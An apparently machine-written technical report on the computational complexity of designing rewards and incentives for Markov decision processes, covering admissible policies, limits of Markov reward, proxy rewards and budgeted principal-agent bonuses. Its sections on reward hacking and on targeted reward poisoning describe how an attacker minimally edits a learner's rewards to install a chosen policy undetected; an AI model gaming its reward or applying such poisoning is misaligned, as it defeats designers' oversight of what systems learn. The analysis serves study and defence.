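# Computational hardness of designing incentives that rule out every unwanted behaviour

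## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Incentive design is the study of how to set terms under which someone else will choose to act well. An employer writes a bonus scheme, and the employee decides how to work. A government sets the rules of an auction, and the bidders decide what to bid. An engineer writes a reward function for a learning program, and the program learns whatever behaviour collects the most reward. In each case, a designer first fixes the rewards, payments or rules, and an agent then does whatever benefits it most under them.

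Designers of incentives often want to ensure that nothing an agent might do in pursuit of its reward is unacceptable, which is a stronger requirement than a good result on average. This report is about whether such incentives can be computed in a reasonable amount of time, which is a separate question from whether they exist. The answer depends heavily on details that look minor, so the terms need to be defined carefully. Most of them come from the simplest setting, in which a designer can attach a reward to every move a single agent makes.

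### The agent and its environment

The standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, and a probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a distribution σ over starting states, a reward R(s, a) for each state and action, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The definitions that follow come from *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022), which treats the problem in almost this form.

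A policy π assigns an action π(s) to each state s. The occupancy of a state under a policy, μ(π, s), is how often the agent visits that state when following the policy, with later visits discounted. Formally, it is (1 − γ) times the expected sum of γ^(t−1) over all steps t at which the agent is in s. The factor (1 − γ) makes the occupancies of all states add up to 1, so they can be read as shares of the agent's time. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the agent spends the first step in state A and every later step in state B, then A has occupancy 0.1 and B has occupancy 0.9.

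The score of a policy is its average reward, weighted by these shares:

ρ(π, R) = Σ μ(π, s) · R(s, π(s)), summed over all states s.

If the agent in the example earns 5 for its action in A and 1 for each action in B, its score is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

Real agents rarely find the exact optimum, so Banihashem and colleagues assume that the agent adopts some ε-optimal policy, meaning one whose score is greater than the best achievable score minus a small positive number ε. They also assume that the agent plans in advance from a model supplied by the designer, and that this model is accurate in everything except possibly the rewards. The basic problem excludes errors that an agent might make while learning by trial and error.

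### What the designer wants

The admissible policies are the ones the designer is willing to accept. The designer usually describes them by listing the allowed actions for each state. A policy is admissible if it takes an allowed action in every state it visits. What it would do in states with occupancy zero does not matter, since the agent never reaches them.

The goal is to find a reward R under which every ε-optimal policy is admissible. Equivalently, under R, some admissible policy must beat every inadmissible policy by at least ε.

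The requirement covers every ε-optimal policy because the designer cannot control which one the agent will choose. Theorists call this pessimistic tie-breaking, meaning that the designer plans for the worst of the options that are about equally good for the agent. Under optimistic tie-breaking, the agent would pick the designer's favourite of these options, which would make the problem trivial. The designer could set every reward to zero, and every policy, including any admissible one, would then be optimal.

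The goal has the logical form "there is a reward such that, for all policies, if the policy is ε-optimal then it is admissible". There are far too many policies to check a proposed reward against them one at a time. With 4 actions in each of 20 states there are 4²⁰ policies, or about 1.1 trillion. With 100 states there are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, while the description of the MDP grows only modestly.

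Finding the best policy in an ordinary MDP is also a search over all these policies, but a well-known method solves it efficiently, so this count alone does not show that the problem is hard. The method uses an unknown x(s, a) for each state-action pair, which stands for the share of time that the agent spends in s and takes a. The time spent in a state s′ must equal (1 − γ)σ(s′), from starting there, plus γ times the flow into s′ from all state-action pairs. These equations and the score are linear in the unknowns, so the task is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. For the MDP with 20 states, it has 80 unknowns in place of a trillion policies.

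Such shortcuts may stop working when the problem changes slightly. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) examines agents that can see in advance where their next few actions would take them. Planning is tractable for an agent that sees one step ahead but intractable for one that sees two. Banihashem and colleagues explain intuitively that their reward design problem is difficult because the number of admissible policies is exponential. This intuition is reasonable, but it cannot be the full explanation.

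The designer's goal is closely related to what AI safety researchers call outer alignment. Evan Hubinger described outer alignment on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the problem of matching the training loss function to the goals humans actually have. Hubinger's 2020 post *clarifying inner alignment terminology* defines an objective as outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, are trying to do what their designers want.

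### What "hard" means

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an efficient algorithm. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that quickly. Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying them all.

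A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. If problem X reduces to problem Y, a fast algorithm for Y yields a fast algorithm for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. Fortnow points out that finding groups of friends, colouring maps with three colours and tens of thousands of other problems all reduce to each other, so either all of them have a fast algorithm or none does.

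A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce one known NP-hard problem to it. The definition extends to optimisation tasks such as finding the cheapest reward that works. Anyone who could compute the lowest cost could also say whether it is at most some number c, so if that yes-or-no question is hard, the optimisation is too.

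A hardness-of-approximation result is stronger because it shows that even finding a solution within a stated factor of the best one is NP-hard. The typical proof is a reduction that turns every "yes" instance of a hard problem into a task with a solution of low objective value, and every "no" instance into a task whose solutions all have far higher values. Any algorithm that came within the factor could tell the two apart. In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that this makes many optimisation problems NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than semidefinite programming, one of the field's main tools, already does.

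The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one of two larger classes that also come up in the study of incentives, contains problems of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some quickly checkable condition holds?" The designer's goal has this form, with the reward as x and the policy as y, so it is no higher than the second level as long as the rewards do not need too many digits to write down. It may be much lower if, as with the linear program above, the "for every" part can be checked without trying each y.

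PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and the second level, and most researchers believe it is larger than both. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) gives a closely related example in which an agent has only partial information about its state. Deciding whether the agent has a strategy certain to avoid a list of forbidden state-action pairs for a given number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

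NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It rules out a method that is fast and correct on every input, but the inputs people care about may still be easy. Fortnow points out on the Computational Complexity blog that P and NP could differ even if existing solvers and neural networks work perfectly well on the problems anyone needs to solve.

NP-hardness is also conditional, because it rules out an efficient general algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation*. In the last week of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an analogous statement about computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) ranks this as the field's most important result of the year, but the result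 does not settle whether P = NP. If P equalled NP, the problems at the second level would also be efficiently solvable, and most of the hardness results about incentives would no longer rule out efficient algorithms.

"NP-hard" does not mean "takes exponential time". People usually read it that way because of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic problem about satisfying logical formulas requires exponential time. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models disproved the hypothesis in October 2026. Some NP-hard problems may take more than polynomial time but less than exponential time.

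### Why the basic problem is easy

The designer's problem is not NP-hard in its basic form, where the designer knows the environment, can set rewards to any value, and describes the admissible policies by lists of allowed actions. In this case, a suitable reward exists whenever there is an admissible policy, and it is easy to write down.

Banihashem and colleagues prove the existence part with a short construction. The designer picks any admissible policy π and assigns a reward of t to the action that π prescribes in each state it visits, and 0 to everything else. An agent that follows π receives t at every step, so its score is exactly t. An inadmissible policy, by definition, takes a forbidden action in some state it visits. Since π is admissible, it never prescribes that action in that state, so an agent following the inadmissible policy receives nothing there. If the agent spends a share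 μ of its time in that state, its score is at most t − μt. The gap between the two policies' scores is then at least μt, which is larger than ε when t is larger than ε/μ. To cover all inadmissible policies at once, the designer uses the smallest value that μ can take.

For instance, let ε = 0.1 and let the smallest visit frequency be 0.05, which is the occupancy, at γ = 0.9, of a state where the agent starts half the time and never returns. Then any t above 0.1/0.05 = 2 is enough. At t = 2.5, the admissible policy scores 2.5 and every inadmissible policy scores at most 2.375, which is outside the ε-optimal range. At t = 1, the scores could be as close as 1 and 0.95, so the agent might well end up with the inadmissible policy.

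The designer needs an admissible policy to begin with, and simple pruning will find one if it exists. The designer repeatedly deletes every state with no remaining allowed action and every action that might lead to a deleted state, until nothing changes. If all the starting states survive, any choice among the remaining actions is admissible. Otherwise, no admissible policy exists. The designer also needs a lower bound on the smallest visit frequency, and a crude one is enough, so there is no need to search through all the policies. In an MDP with n states, where every nonzero starting or transition probability is at least p, any state that a policy ever visits can be reached under that policy within n − 1 moves. The state's occupancy is then at least (1 − γ) · γ^(n−1) · pⁿ.

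This bound can give a very large reward. With 10 states, γ = 0.9, p = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the designer would set t at about 2,650, and each additional state more than doubles t. This growth is computationally harmless because the number of digits in t grows only in proportion to the number of states, but a designer might strongly object to such a large reward in practice.

Hardness therefore needs a further ingredient, and there are several candidates. The designer may have to minimise a cost, such as how far the new reward function departs from an existing one, and Banihashem and colleagues proved that finding a change that even approximately minimises this cost is NP-hard. A budget may limit the designer's total payments. With several agents, the best action for one depends on what the others do. Agents may have private information, such as how much an item is worth to them, which they will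 reveal truthfully only if it is in their interest. Their actions may be hidden, so that the designer can pay only for results that depend partly on luck. The designer may also be unable to state the goal precisely, or may not know the environment. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that when the transition probabilities may lie anywhere in a general convex set, it can be NP-hard merely to work out how badly one fixed policy might do.

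## When no reward function separates good policies from bad ones

A suitable reward always exists in the basic problem because only one admissible policy has to score highest. A designer may also want the agent to be free to choose any admissible policy, or want mediocre behaviour to score higher than dangerous behaviour in case the agent never finds the optimum. Under these stronger requirements, there may be no suitable reward.

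Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied this question to test Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", the idea that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. They consider Markov rewards, which depend on the agent's current move and not on anything that happened earlier. A designer can state a task in three ways:

- as a set of acceptable policies;
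- as an ordering of policies, which may be partial (for example, some are great, some are good and some are to be avoided);
- as an ordering of trajectories, which are the sequences of states and actions that the agent might go through.

The first kind of task has a strict reading and a looser one. On the strict reading, every acceptable policy must be optimal and no other policy may be. On the looser reading, acceptable policies may have different scores as long as each scores higher than every unacceptable one.

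Abel and colleagues proved that for each kind of task, some environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward can express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the result as if every finite environment had such a task. That is too strong, since in an environment with a single state the designer can give a reward of 1 for each good action and 0 for the others.

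### A two-state example

Suppose an agent moves between states 1 and 2 and can take action a or b in each. Its actions do not affect where it goes next, and it spends half its time in each state. Let "ab" stand for the policy that takes a in state 1 and b in state 2. The designer wants the agent to take the same action in both states, so aa and bb are good, while ab and ba are bad. (Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this task, in which the good policies take different actions.)

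The score of each policy is half its reward in state 1 plus half its reward in state 2. Adding up the scores of aa and bb gives half the sum of all four rewards, and so does adding up the scores of ab and ba. Therefore, whatever the rewards are,

V(aa) + V(bb) = V(ab) + V(ba).

If aa and bb both beat ab and ba, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. This is because an agent's expected return under a Markov reward depends only on how often it takes each action in each state. An agent that tosses a coin once to choose between aa and bb takes action a half the time in each state, and so does an agent that tosses a coin once to choose between ab and ba. Every Markov reward therefore gives the two agents the same expected return.

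However, the designer can easily make one good policy score highest. If the designer gives a reward of 1 for a in either state and 0 for b, then aa scores 1, ab and ba score 0.5, and bb scores 0. No bad policy is optimal, or even ε-optimal for any ε up to 0.5. The good policy bb scores lowest, but that doesn't matter if the designer only wants to avoid bad policies.

The strict and loose readings differ when bb is the only bad policy. The same reward satisfies the loose reading, because all three good policies score higher than bb. No reward can satisfy the strict reading, because it would have to give aa, ab and ba the same score, and the equation would then give bb that score too.

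| What the designer demands | Good policies: aa, bb | Good policies: aa, ab, ba |
|---|---|---|
| Every good policy is optimal and no bad one is | Impossible | Impossible |
| Every good policy beats every bad one | Impossible | Possible |
| No bad policy is optimal | Possible | Possible |

A reward can meet the strict demand exactly when a list of allowed actions for each state describes the good policies. A policy is optimal if it takes one of the best available actions in every state it visits, so such lists always describe the optimal policies. Conversely, given such lists, the designer can give a reward of 1 for every allowed action and 0 for every forbidden one. All the good policies then score 1 and all the others score less. A goal fails this test if it makes the right action in one state depend on what the agent does in another. "Take the same action in both states" is an example,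 because lists that permit both aa and bb must allow both actions in both states, and so they also permit ab and ba.

Ranking policies is more demanding than separating good ones from bad. There are 24 ways to rank the four policies without ties, but the equation allows only 8, since the opposite of the top policy must come last. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) found that rewards can produce 12 of the 24 rankings in a similar environment where the agent's action determines its next state.

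Abel and colleagues also estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. The proportion that rewards could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Rewards could often express a set under the looser reading when they could not under the strict one. But designers do not choose acceptable policies at random, so these results are weak evidence of how often the problem would come up in practice.

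### Deciding whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or correctly reports that there is none. It is a linear program in which the rewards are the unknowns. For any policy, the share of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair is a fixed number, so the policy's score is linear in the rewards. "Policy π beats policy π′ by at least δ" is then a linear inequality. The program finds the rewards, within a fixed range, that make δ as large as possible. If the largest δ is positive, those rewards express the task; otherwise, no rewards can express it.

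When the task is a set of good policies, there may be too many bad policies to compare with the good ones. Abel and colleagues show that it is enough to check the bad policies that differ from some good policy in a single state. With 20 states and 4 actions, each good policy has at most 60 such neighbours. The proof relies on the fact that an agent can get from any policy to any optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its score. If every good policy beats all these bad neighbours, a path that starts at a good policy can never leave the good set, so all the optimal policies are good. A path that starts at a bad policy must therefore enter the good set. The last bad policy on that path is one of the neighbours, so every good policy beats it. It scores at least as much as the first policy on the path, so every good policy beats that one too.

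In the two-state example, with aa and bb as the good policies, the program requires that V(aa) = V(bb) and that V(aa) exceed both V(ab) and V(ba) by at least δ. Adding the two inequalities gives 2V(aa) ≥ V(ab) + V(ba) + 2δ. But 2V(aa) = V(aa) + V(bb) = V(ab) + V(ba), so δ cannot be positive, and the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its input includes a list of every good policy or, for an ordering, every comparison that the designer cares about. This list can be very long. For example, allowing two actions in each of 20 states gives over a million good policies. In that case, the designer can skip the algorithm and give a reward of 1 for each allowed action. The result does not provide an efficient method for other goals that can be stated briefly but that very many policies satisfy.

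The algorithm must also be able to use any number as a reward. If the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, deciding whether some reward produces a given list of comparisons is NP-hard. Abel and colleagues, in their *Appendix*, prove this by a reduction from a version of 3-SAT, the problem of making each variable true or false so that a list of clauses such as "x or y or z" is satisfied. The agent makes a single choice, which leads at random to one of several end states, each with its own reward. Each variable x has two end states, one for "x is true" and one for "x is false", and an action that leads to either with equal probability. The designer requires this action to score strictly between 0 and 1, so exactly one of the two end states must have a reward of 1. For the clause "x or y or z", another action leads to the "true" states of x, y and z with equal probability. The designer requires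 it to score more than 0, so at least one of those states must have a reward of 1. Clauses with negated variables work similarly. Rewards that meet all the requirements therefore give a solution to the 3-SAT problem. If fractions were allowed, the designer could meet all these requirements by giving every variable's end states a reward of 0.5.

The designer may also need to know the environment to choose a reward function. Abel and colleagues describe a task that can be expressed by a reward function in each of two environments, but not by the same one in both. The good policies take action a in state 1 and action b in state 2. In the first environment, these actions bring the agent to state 1 and keep it there, while in the second they do the same for state 2. If rewards depend only on the state, the designer has to favour state 1 in the first environment and state 2 in the second. Rewarding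 the two actions directly would solve this case, though Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards on state-action pairs.

### Rewards with memory and multiple rewards

The reward hypothesis therefore holds only under certain conditions, which Bowling and colleagues (2022) set out to specify completely in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. In Abel and Ho's summary, a Markov reward can represent preferences over policies if and only if those preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth called temporal γ-indifference. Designers can turn to richer kinds of reward for goals that break these conditions.

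One option is to let the reward depend on the past. A reward machine is a simple automaton that tracks relevant events and sets the reward accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as keeping just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into a Markov one. In the two-state example, a machine that remembers the agent's last action could give a reward of 1 whenever the agent repeats it. The policies aa and bb would then always receive the full reward, while ab and ba would lose some each time the agent changed state. This works because the last action becomes part of the state, which makes "repeat your last action" an ordinary list of allowed actions. However, the added memory makes the MDP larger, and a goal that depends on a long history may need a very large memory.

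A designer can also use several rewards at once. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, counts a policy as acceptable if it reaches a threshold on each of them. Suppose a reward gives 1 for a in state 1, −1 for a in state 2, and 0 for b in either state. Then aa and bb both score 0, ab scores 0.5 and ba scores −0.5. Setting a threshold of −0.25 on both this reward and its negative requires a score between −0.25 and 0.25, which admits aa and bb and excludes ab and ba.

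Miura proves that thresholds can pick out any set of deterministic policies, as long as no good policy spends its time in exactly the same way as a bad one, but the proof may use as many rewards as there are bad policies. The thresholds in the example would also admit an agent that tosses a coin at every step, because it scores 0 on average even though its actions often differ.

Designers cannot always combine several rewards into one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of all policies based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. A single reward therefore cannot give safety absolute priority over speed, except in degenerate cases, because under any fixed weights a large enough gain in speed would outweigh a small enough loss of safety. These results concern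 rankings of all policies, so they do not affect a designer who only wants one particular deterministic policy to be optimal.

More expressive ways of stating objectives tend to be harder to work with. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 of them and argues that none is both more expressive than all the others and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

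### Imperfect rewards

A designer who cannot write down the true reward might use a simpler proxy reward instead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and an agent that improves its proxy score can never lower its true score.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not. This second proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.5, has a proxy score of 0.5 and a true score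 of 0.5. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.4 and always cleaning the kitchen has a lower proxy score, 0.4, but a higher true score, 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite MDP where the agent may use any stochastic policy (one that chooses actions at random with set probabilities), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Both scores are linear in the shares of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair. Unless two linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. An agent that takes every action with nonzero probability can make such a change by adjusting its probabilities slightly. Considering only policies with near-optimal proxy scores does not help, because small adjustments are still possible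 among them.

Skalse and colleagues show a more encouraging result for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic ones, which have gaps between policies. For these sets, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. They start from the true reward and change it gradually until two policies that the true reward ranks differently first become tied. At that point, the new reward has lost a distinction but has not reversed any. In the two-state example, if the true reward gives 1 for a in either state, a proxy that rewards a only in state 1 is unhackable among the four deterministic policies.

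*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to this theorem: the policies' time shares must not all lie on a single line. If they do, every reward function ranks the policies in one fixed order, in the reverse order, or as all tied, so a proxy cannot tie some policies and still rank others. The paper also extends the analysis to an agent whose model of the environment is wrong. Over all stochastic policies, a wrong model reverses the ranking of some pair unless it ranks every policy correctly or all policies score the same under either the wrong model or the true one. The guarantee for rewards on finite sets of policies does not carry over to wrong models. The reversals are small if the model is accurate and the agent does not look far ahead. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 and the model's transition probabilities are off by at most δ (in total variation distance).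 With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, if the two models rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, the gap in total discounted reward cannot exceed about 100δ under both models. When γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 10,000δ.

Requiring a reward to be unhackable is much stricter than the designer's original goal. A reversed pair of policies makes a reward hackable even if both policies are acceptable, or if the agent would never choose either. The reward that gives 1 for allowed actions and 0 for forbidden ones is hackable with respect to almost any true reward, yet it reliably keeps an optimising agent away from forbidden actions. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict".

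*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker definition that compares the agent with a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy is hackable only if a policy optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method for correcting a proxy rules out hacking in this sense. Ruling out such hacking is close to requiring that no bad policy be optimal, where "bad" means worse than the base policy.

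## Paying an agent to follow a chosen policy

A designer who can set rewards freely can always steer the agent to some admissible policy. But most designers start with existing rewards, and changing them costs something. An employee, for example, already prefers some tasks to others, and every bonus comes out of the employer's budget. If the designer has already chosen one policy for the agent to follow, called the target policy, there is usually an efficient way to find the cheapest change in rewards that makes the agent follow it. The problem becomes hard when the designer has a limited budget and must also choose which policy to pay for.

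### One target policy

Much of the research on target policies comes from computer security, where the designer is an attacker. In targeted reward poisoning, the attacker alters the rewards that a learning program receives so that it learns the target policy. The attacker keeps the change small to avoid detection. An employer who wants to keep incentives small faces much the same mathematical problem.

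Suppose that in a single state, the target action has a reward of 1 and a rival action has a reward of 3. The designer wants the target action to win by at least 0.5, so the difference between the two rewards has to change by 2.5. If the cost is the Euclidean distance between the old and new rewards, the designer minimizes it by splitting the change equally. The target's reward rises by 1.25 to 2.25 and the rival's falls by 1.25 to 1.75, a distance of √(1.25² + 1.25²) ≈ 1.77. Lowering only the rival's reward would give a distance of 2.5.

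With more states, the agent also considers where each action leads. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that works from a fixed set of records, each listing a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The learner estimates the transition probabilities and average rewards from them, then computes the best policy. The attacker knows this procedure and can edit only the rewards.

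This is a bi-level problem, meaning that one optimisation problem sits inside another. The attacker minimises the size of the edit, subject to the condition that the target policy solves the learner's own optimisation problem. Such problems are often very hard, but here the attacker knows in advance what the learner's solution has to be. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward for taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards. Because the target is fixed, Q is linear in the rewards. The target policy π† is the only optimal one if

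Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a.

These conditions are linear inequalities, and the size of the edit is a convex function, so any local minimum is also a global one. Standard software can therefore find the smallest edit efficiently. Without the margin ε, the target would only have to be strictly better, and there might be no smallest edit because the attacker could always make the change slightly smaller.

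Ma and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has two states. In each state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the other state for a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent would always stay, but the attacker wants it always to move, with a margin of 1. The lowest-cost edit swaps the two rewards in each state. All four rewards change by 1, so the cost is 2. Ma and colleagues also prove that some edit works for every target policy, and they give bounds on its cost that the attacker can compute beforehand. In this example, the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8.

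In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) require the target policy's score, here its long-run average reward per step, to exceed every other policy's by at least ε. This gives one condition for each of the |A|^|S| − 1 other policies, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. But, as in Abel and colleagues' linear program, it is enough to check the policies that differ in a single state, which here are the target's |S| · (|A| − 1) neighbours.

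The same argument about changing one state at a time shows that every other policy scores at least ε less than the target. The last policy before the target on any such path is a neighbour of the target, so it scores at least ε less, and the earlier policies score no more than this neighbour.

As in the basic problem, a wrong action must lose the agent at least ε/μ per visit, where μ is the share of time that the neighbouring policy spends in the state where it differs from the target. Mistakes in rarely visited states are therefore expensive to rule out, because μ is small.

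The resulting problem is convex and always has a solution. Rakhsha and colleagues solved an instance with 100 states and two actions in 0.83 seconds, although it has about 10³⁰ policies. Changing the transition probabilities instead of the rewards is harder, because the shares of time the agent spends in each state also become unknowns, and the problem is no longer convex in general. It may also have no solution. For example, if every action in every state has the same reward, no change in the transitions can make one policy better than another. Finding an approximate solution for changing the transitions with 100 states took 157 seconds. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020) gives bounds on the attack cost when an attacker can manipulate both rewards and transitions.

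The smallest change to the rewards may not add up to the smallest total over time. In the one-state example, the attacker has to supply the extra 1.25 every time the agent takes the target action. Lowering only the rival action's reward is a larger change, but once the agent has learned to avoid that action, the attacker no longer has to alter anything. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that if the attacker leaves the rewards for target actions alone, the average change per step falls towards zero for any learner that makes mistakes less and less often.

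### Targets that skip some states

Rakhsha and colleagues assume that every policy visits every state. Many sensible target policies break this assumption. For example, a robot that should stay out of a room never visits the states inside it. The designer does not care what the robot would do in the room, but what it could do there determines how attractive it is to go in. After one wrong action, the robot could continue in exponentially many ways, and a neighbour of the target policy follows only one of them.

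Banihashem and colleagues deal with this by adding an unknown V(s) for each state that the target policy skips. They require V(s) to be at least the value of every action available there, which makes it at least as high as anything the agent could earn from that state onwards. The target's action in each visited state must beat every alternative even if the agent makes the best possible use of its deviation. These conditions are still linear.

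The margins are difficult to choose. A deviation must lose ε/μ per visit, where μ is the share of time the deviating agent spends in the state. Because this share now depends on what the agent does in the skipped states, Banihashem and colleagues use its smallest possible value. This is always safe, but the resulting margin may be larger than necessary.

The resulting rewards make the agent follow the target in every state that the target visits. Their cost exceeds the minimum by at most the square root of the sum of the squared margins. Suppose the target visits three states with two wrong actions in each, ε is 0.1, and the smallest share is 0.2 in every case. Each margin is then 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and the extra cost is at most 0.5 × √6 ≈ 1.22. This bound does not grow with the size of the original change, but it can be large if some state is rarely visited.

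### Choosing a policy on a budget

A designer often cares about results and would accept any policy that produces them. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) gives the example of parents who want their child to come straight home from school, while the child would rather go to the park and stay there. The parents can offer only limited incentives, which may not be enough to induce the policy they would like best, so they need to find the best one that they can induce. Zhang and Parkes call this problem value-based policy teaching and prove that it is NP-hard. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) shows that a linear program is enough if the designer has already chosen the policy.

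Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, use a similar model. The designer, whom they call the principal, and the agent have separate reward functions, R^P and R^A. The designer offers a bonus R^B(s, a) ≥ 0 for each state and action, and the bonuses can total at most B. The agent chooses a policy that maximises its total R^A + R^B over H steps, breaking ties in the designer's favour, and the designer receives the total R^P under that policy. One application is a navigation app that offers drivers coupons or points for reporting incidents or exploring quieter roads.

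The two models define the budget slightly differently. Ben-Porat and colleagues limit the total bonuses on offer, whether or not the agent collects them, while Zhang and Parkes limit the amount the designer expects to pay.

Both papers prove hardness by a reduction from the knapsack problem. Given items that each have a cost c and a value v, the problem is to choose the most valuable set whose total cost does not exceed a limit. In Ben-Porat and colleagues' reduction, the agent starts by moving at random to one of N states, one for each item. There it can do nothing, which gives both sides 0, or perform a task that costs the agent c and gives the designer v. The agent performs the task only if the bonus for it is at least c, so choosing the bonuses amounts to choosing which items to pack.

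Suppose the budget is 10 and there are three tasks:

| Task | Cost to the agent | Value to the designer | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

A natural rule is to buy the task with the highest value per unit of cost first. The designer then spends 6 on task 1 and gets a value of 9. The remaining 4 cannot buy either of the other tasks. Buying tasks 2 and 3 instead uses the whole budget and gives 13. (The agent reaches each task with probability 1/3, so the designer's expected values are 3 and 4.33.)

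Buying tasks in order of value per cost can fail because the tasks are indivisible. A bonus of 4 for a task that costs the agent 5 achieves nothing. If the designer could pay 4 and get four-fifths of the task's value, this rule would always be optimal. Instead, the designer may have to compare whole combinations of tasks, and 100 tasks have about 10³⁰ combinations.

The other cause of the hardness is the fixed budget. Suppose the designer has no fixed limit but subtracts the expected payments from its own reward. Under any policy, the agent must end up with at least the amount it could earn without bonuses, which can be written V\*. The cheapest bonuses leave it with exactly V\*. If the agent earns V(π, R^A) from its own rewards under policy π, the designer's expected payment is therefore V\* − V(π, R^A), and its net gain is

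V(π, R^P) + V(π, R^A) − V\*.

Since V\* does not depend on π, the designer only needs to find the policy that maximises the sum of the two reward functions, which is an ordinary planning problem. In the example, the designer would buy all three tasks, because each has a value greater than its cost. This argument requires bonuses that depend on the action. Zhang and Parkes attach incentives to states alone, and they leave open the case without a spending limit.

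Zhang and Parkes wrote the problem with a limit as a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For each state and action, one unknown is 1 if the agent takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. Standard solvers find the exact optimum but may take exponential time. With five actions, problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds to solve, and those with 20 states took four to seven minutes.

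Zhang and Parkes also consider a designer who does not know the agent's rewards. The designer guesses rewards that fit the agent's past behaviour and offers incentives that would improve the agent's behaviour if the guess were right. If the agent does not respond as predicted, its response rules out the guess and many similar ones. Their best method needed fewer than seven rounds on average in problems with up to 16 states, but the designer must still solve a mixed integer program in every round.

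### Approximate solutions in two special cases

The knapsack problem is among the easier NP-hard problems because it is only hard when the numbers are large or very precise. When the costs are small whole numbers, it can be solved quickly with dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems first and stores the answers for use in larger ones.

In the example, the designer records the best value for each budget from 0 to 10, adding one task at a time. With task 1 alone, the best value is 0 for budgets up to 5 and 9 for budgets of 6 or more. Adding task 2 changes only the entry for a budget of 5, which becomes 7. For a budget of 10, the designer compares the current best value, 9, with the value of spending 5 on task 3 and the other 5 as well as possible, which is 6 + 7 = 13.

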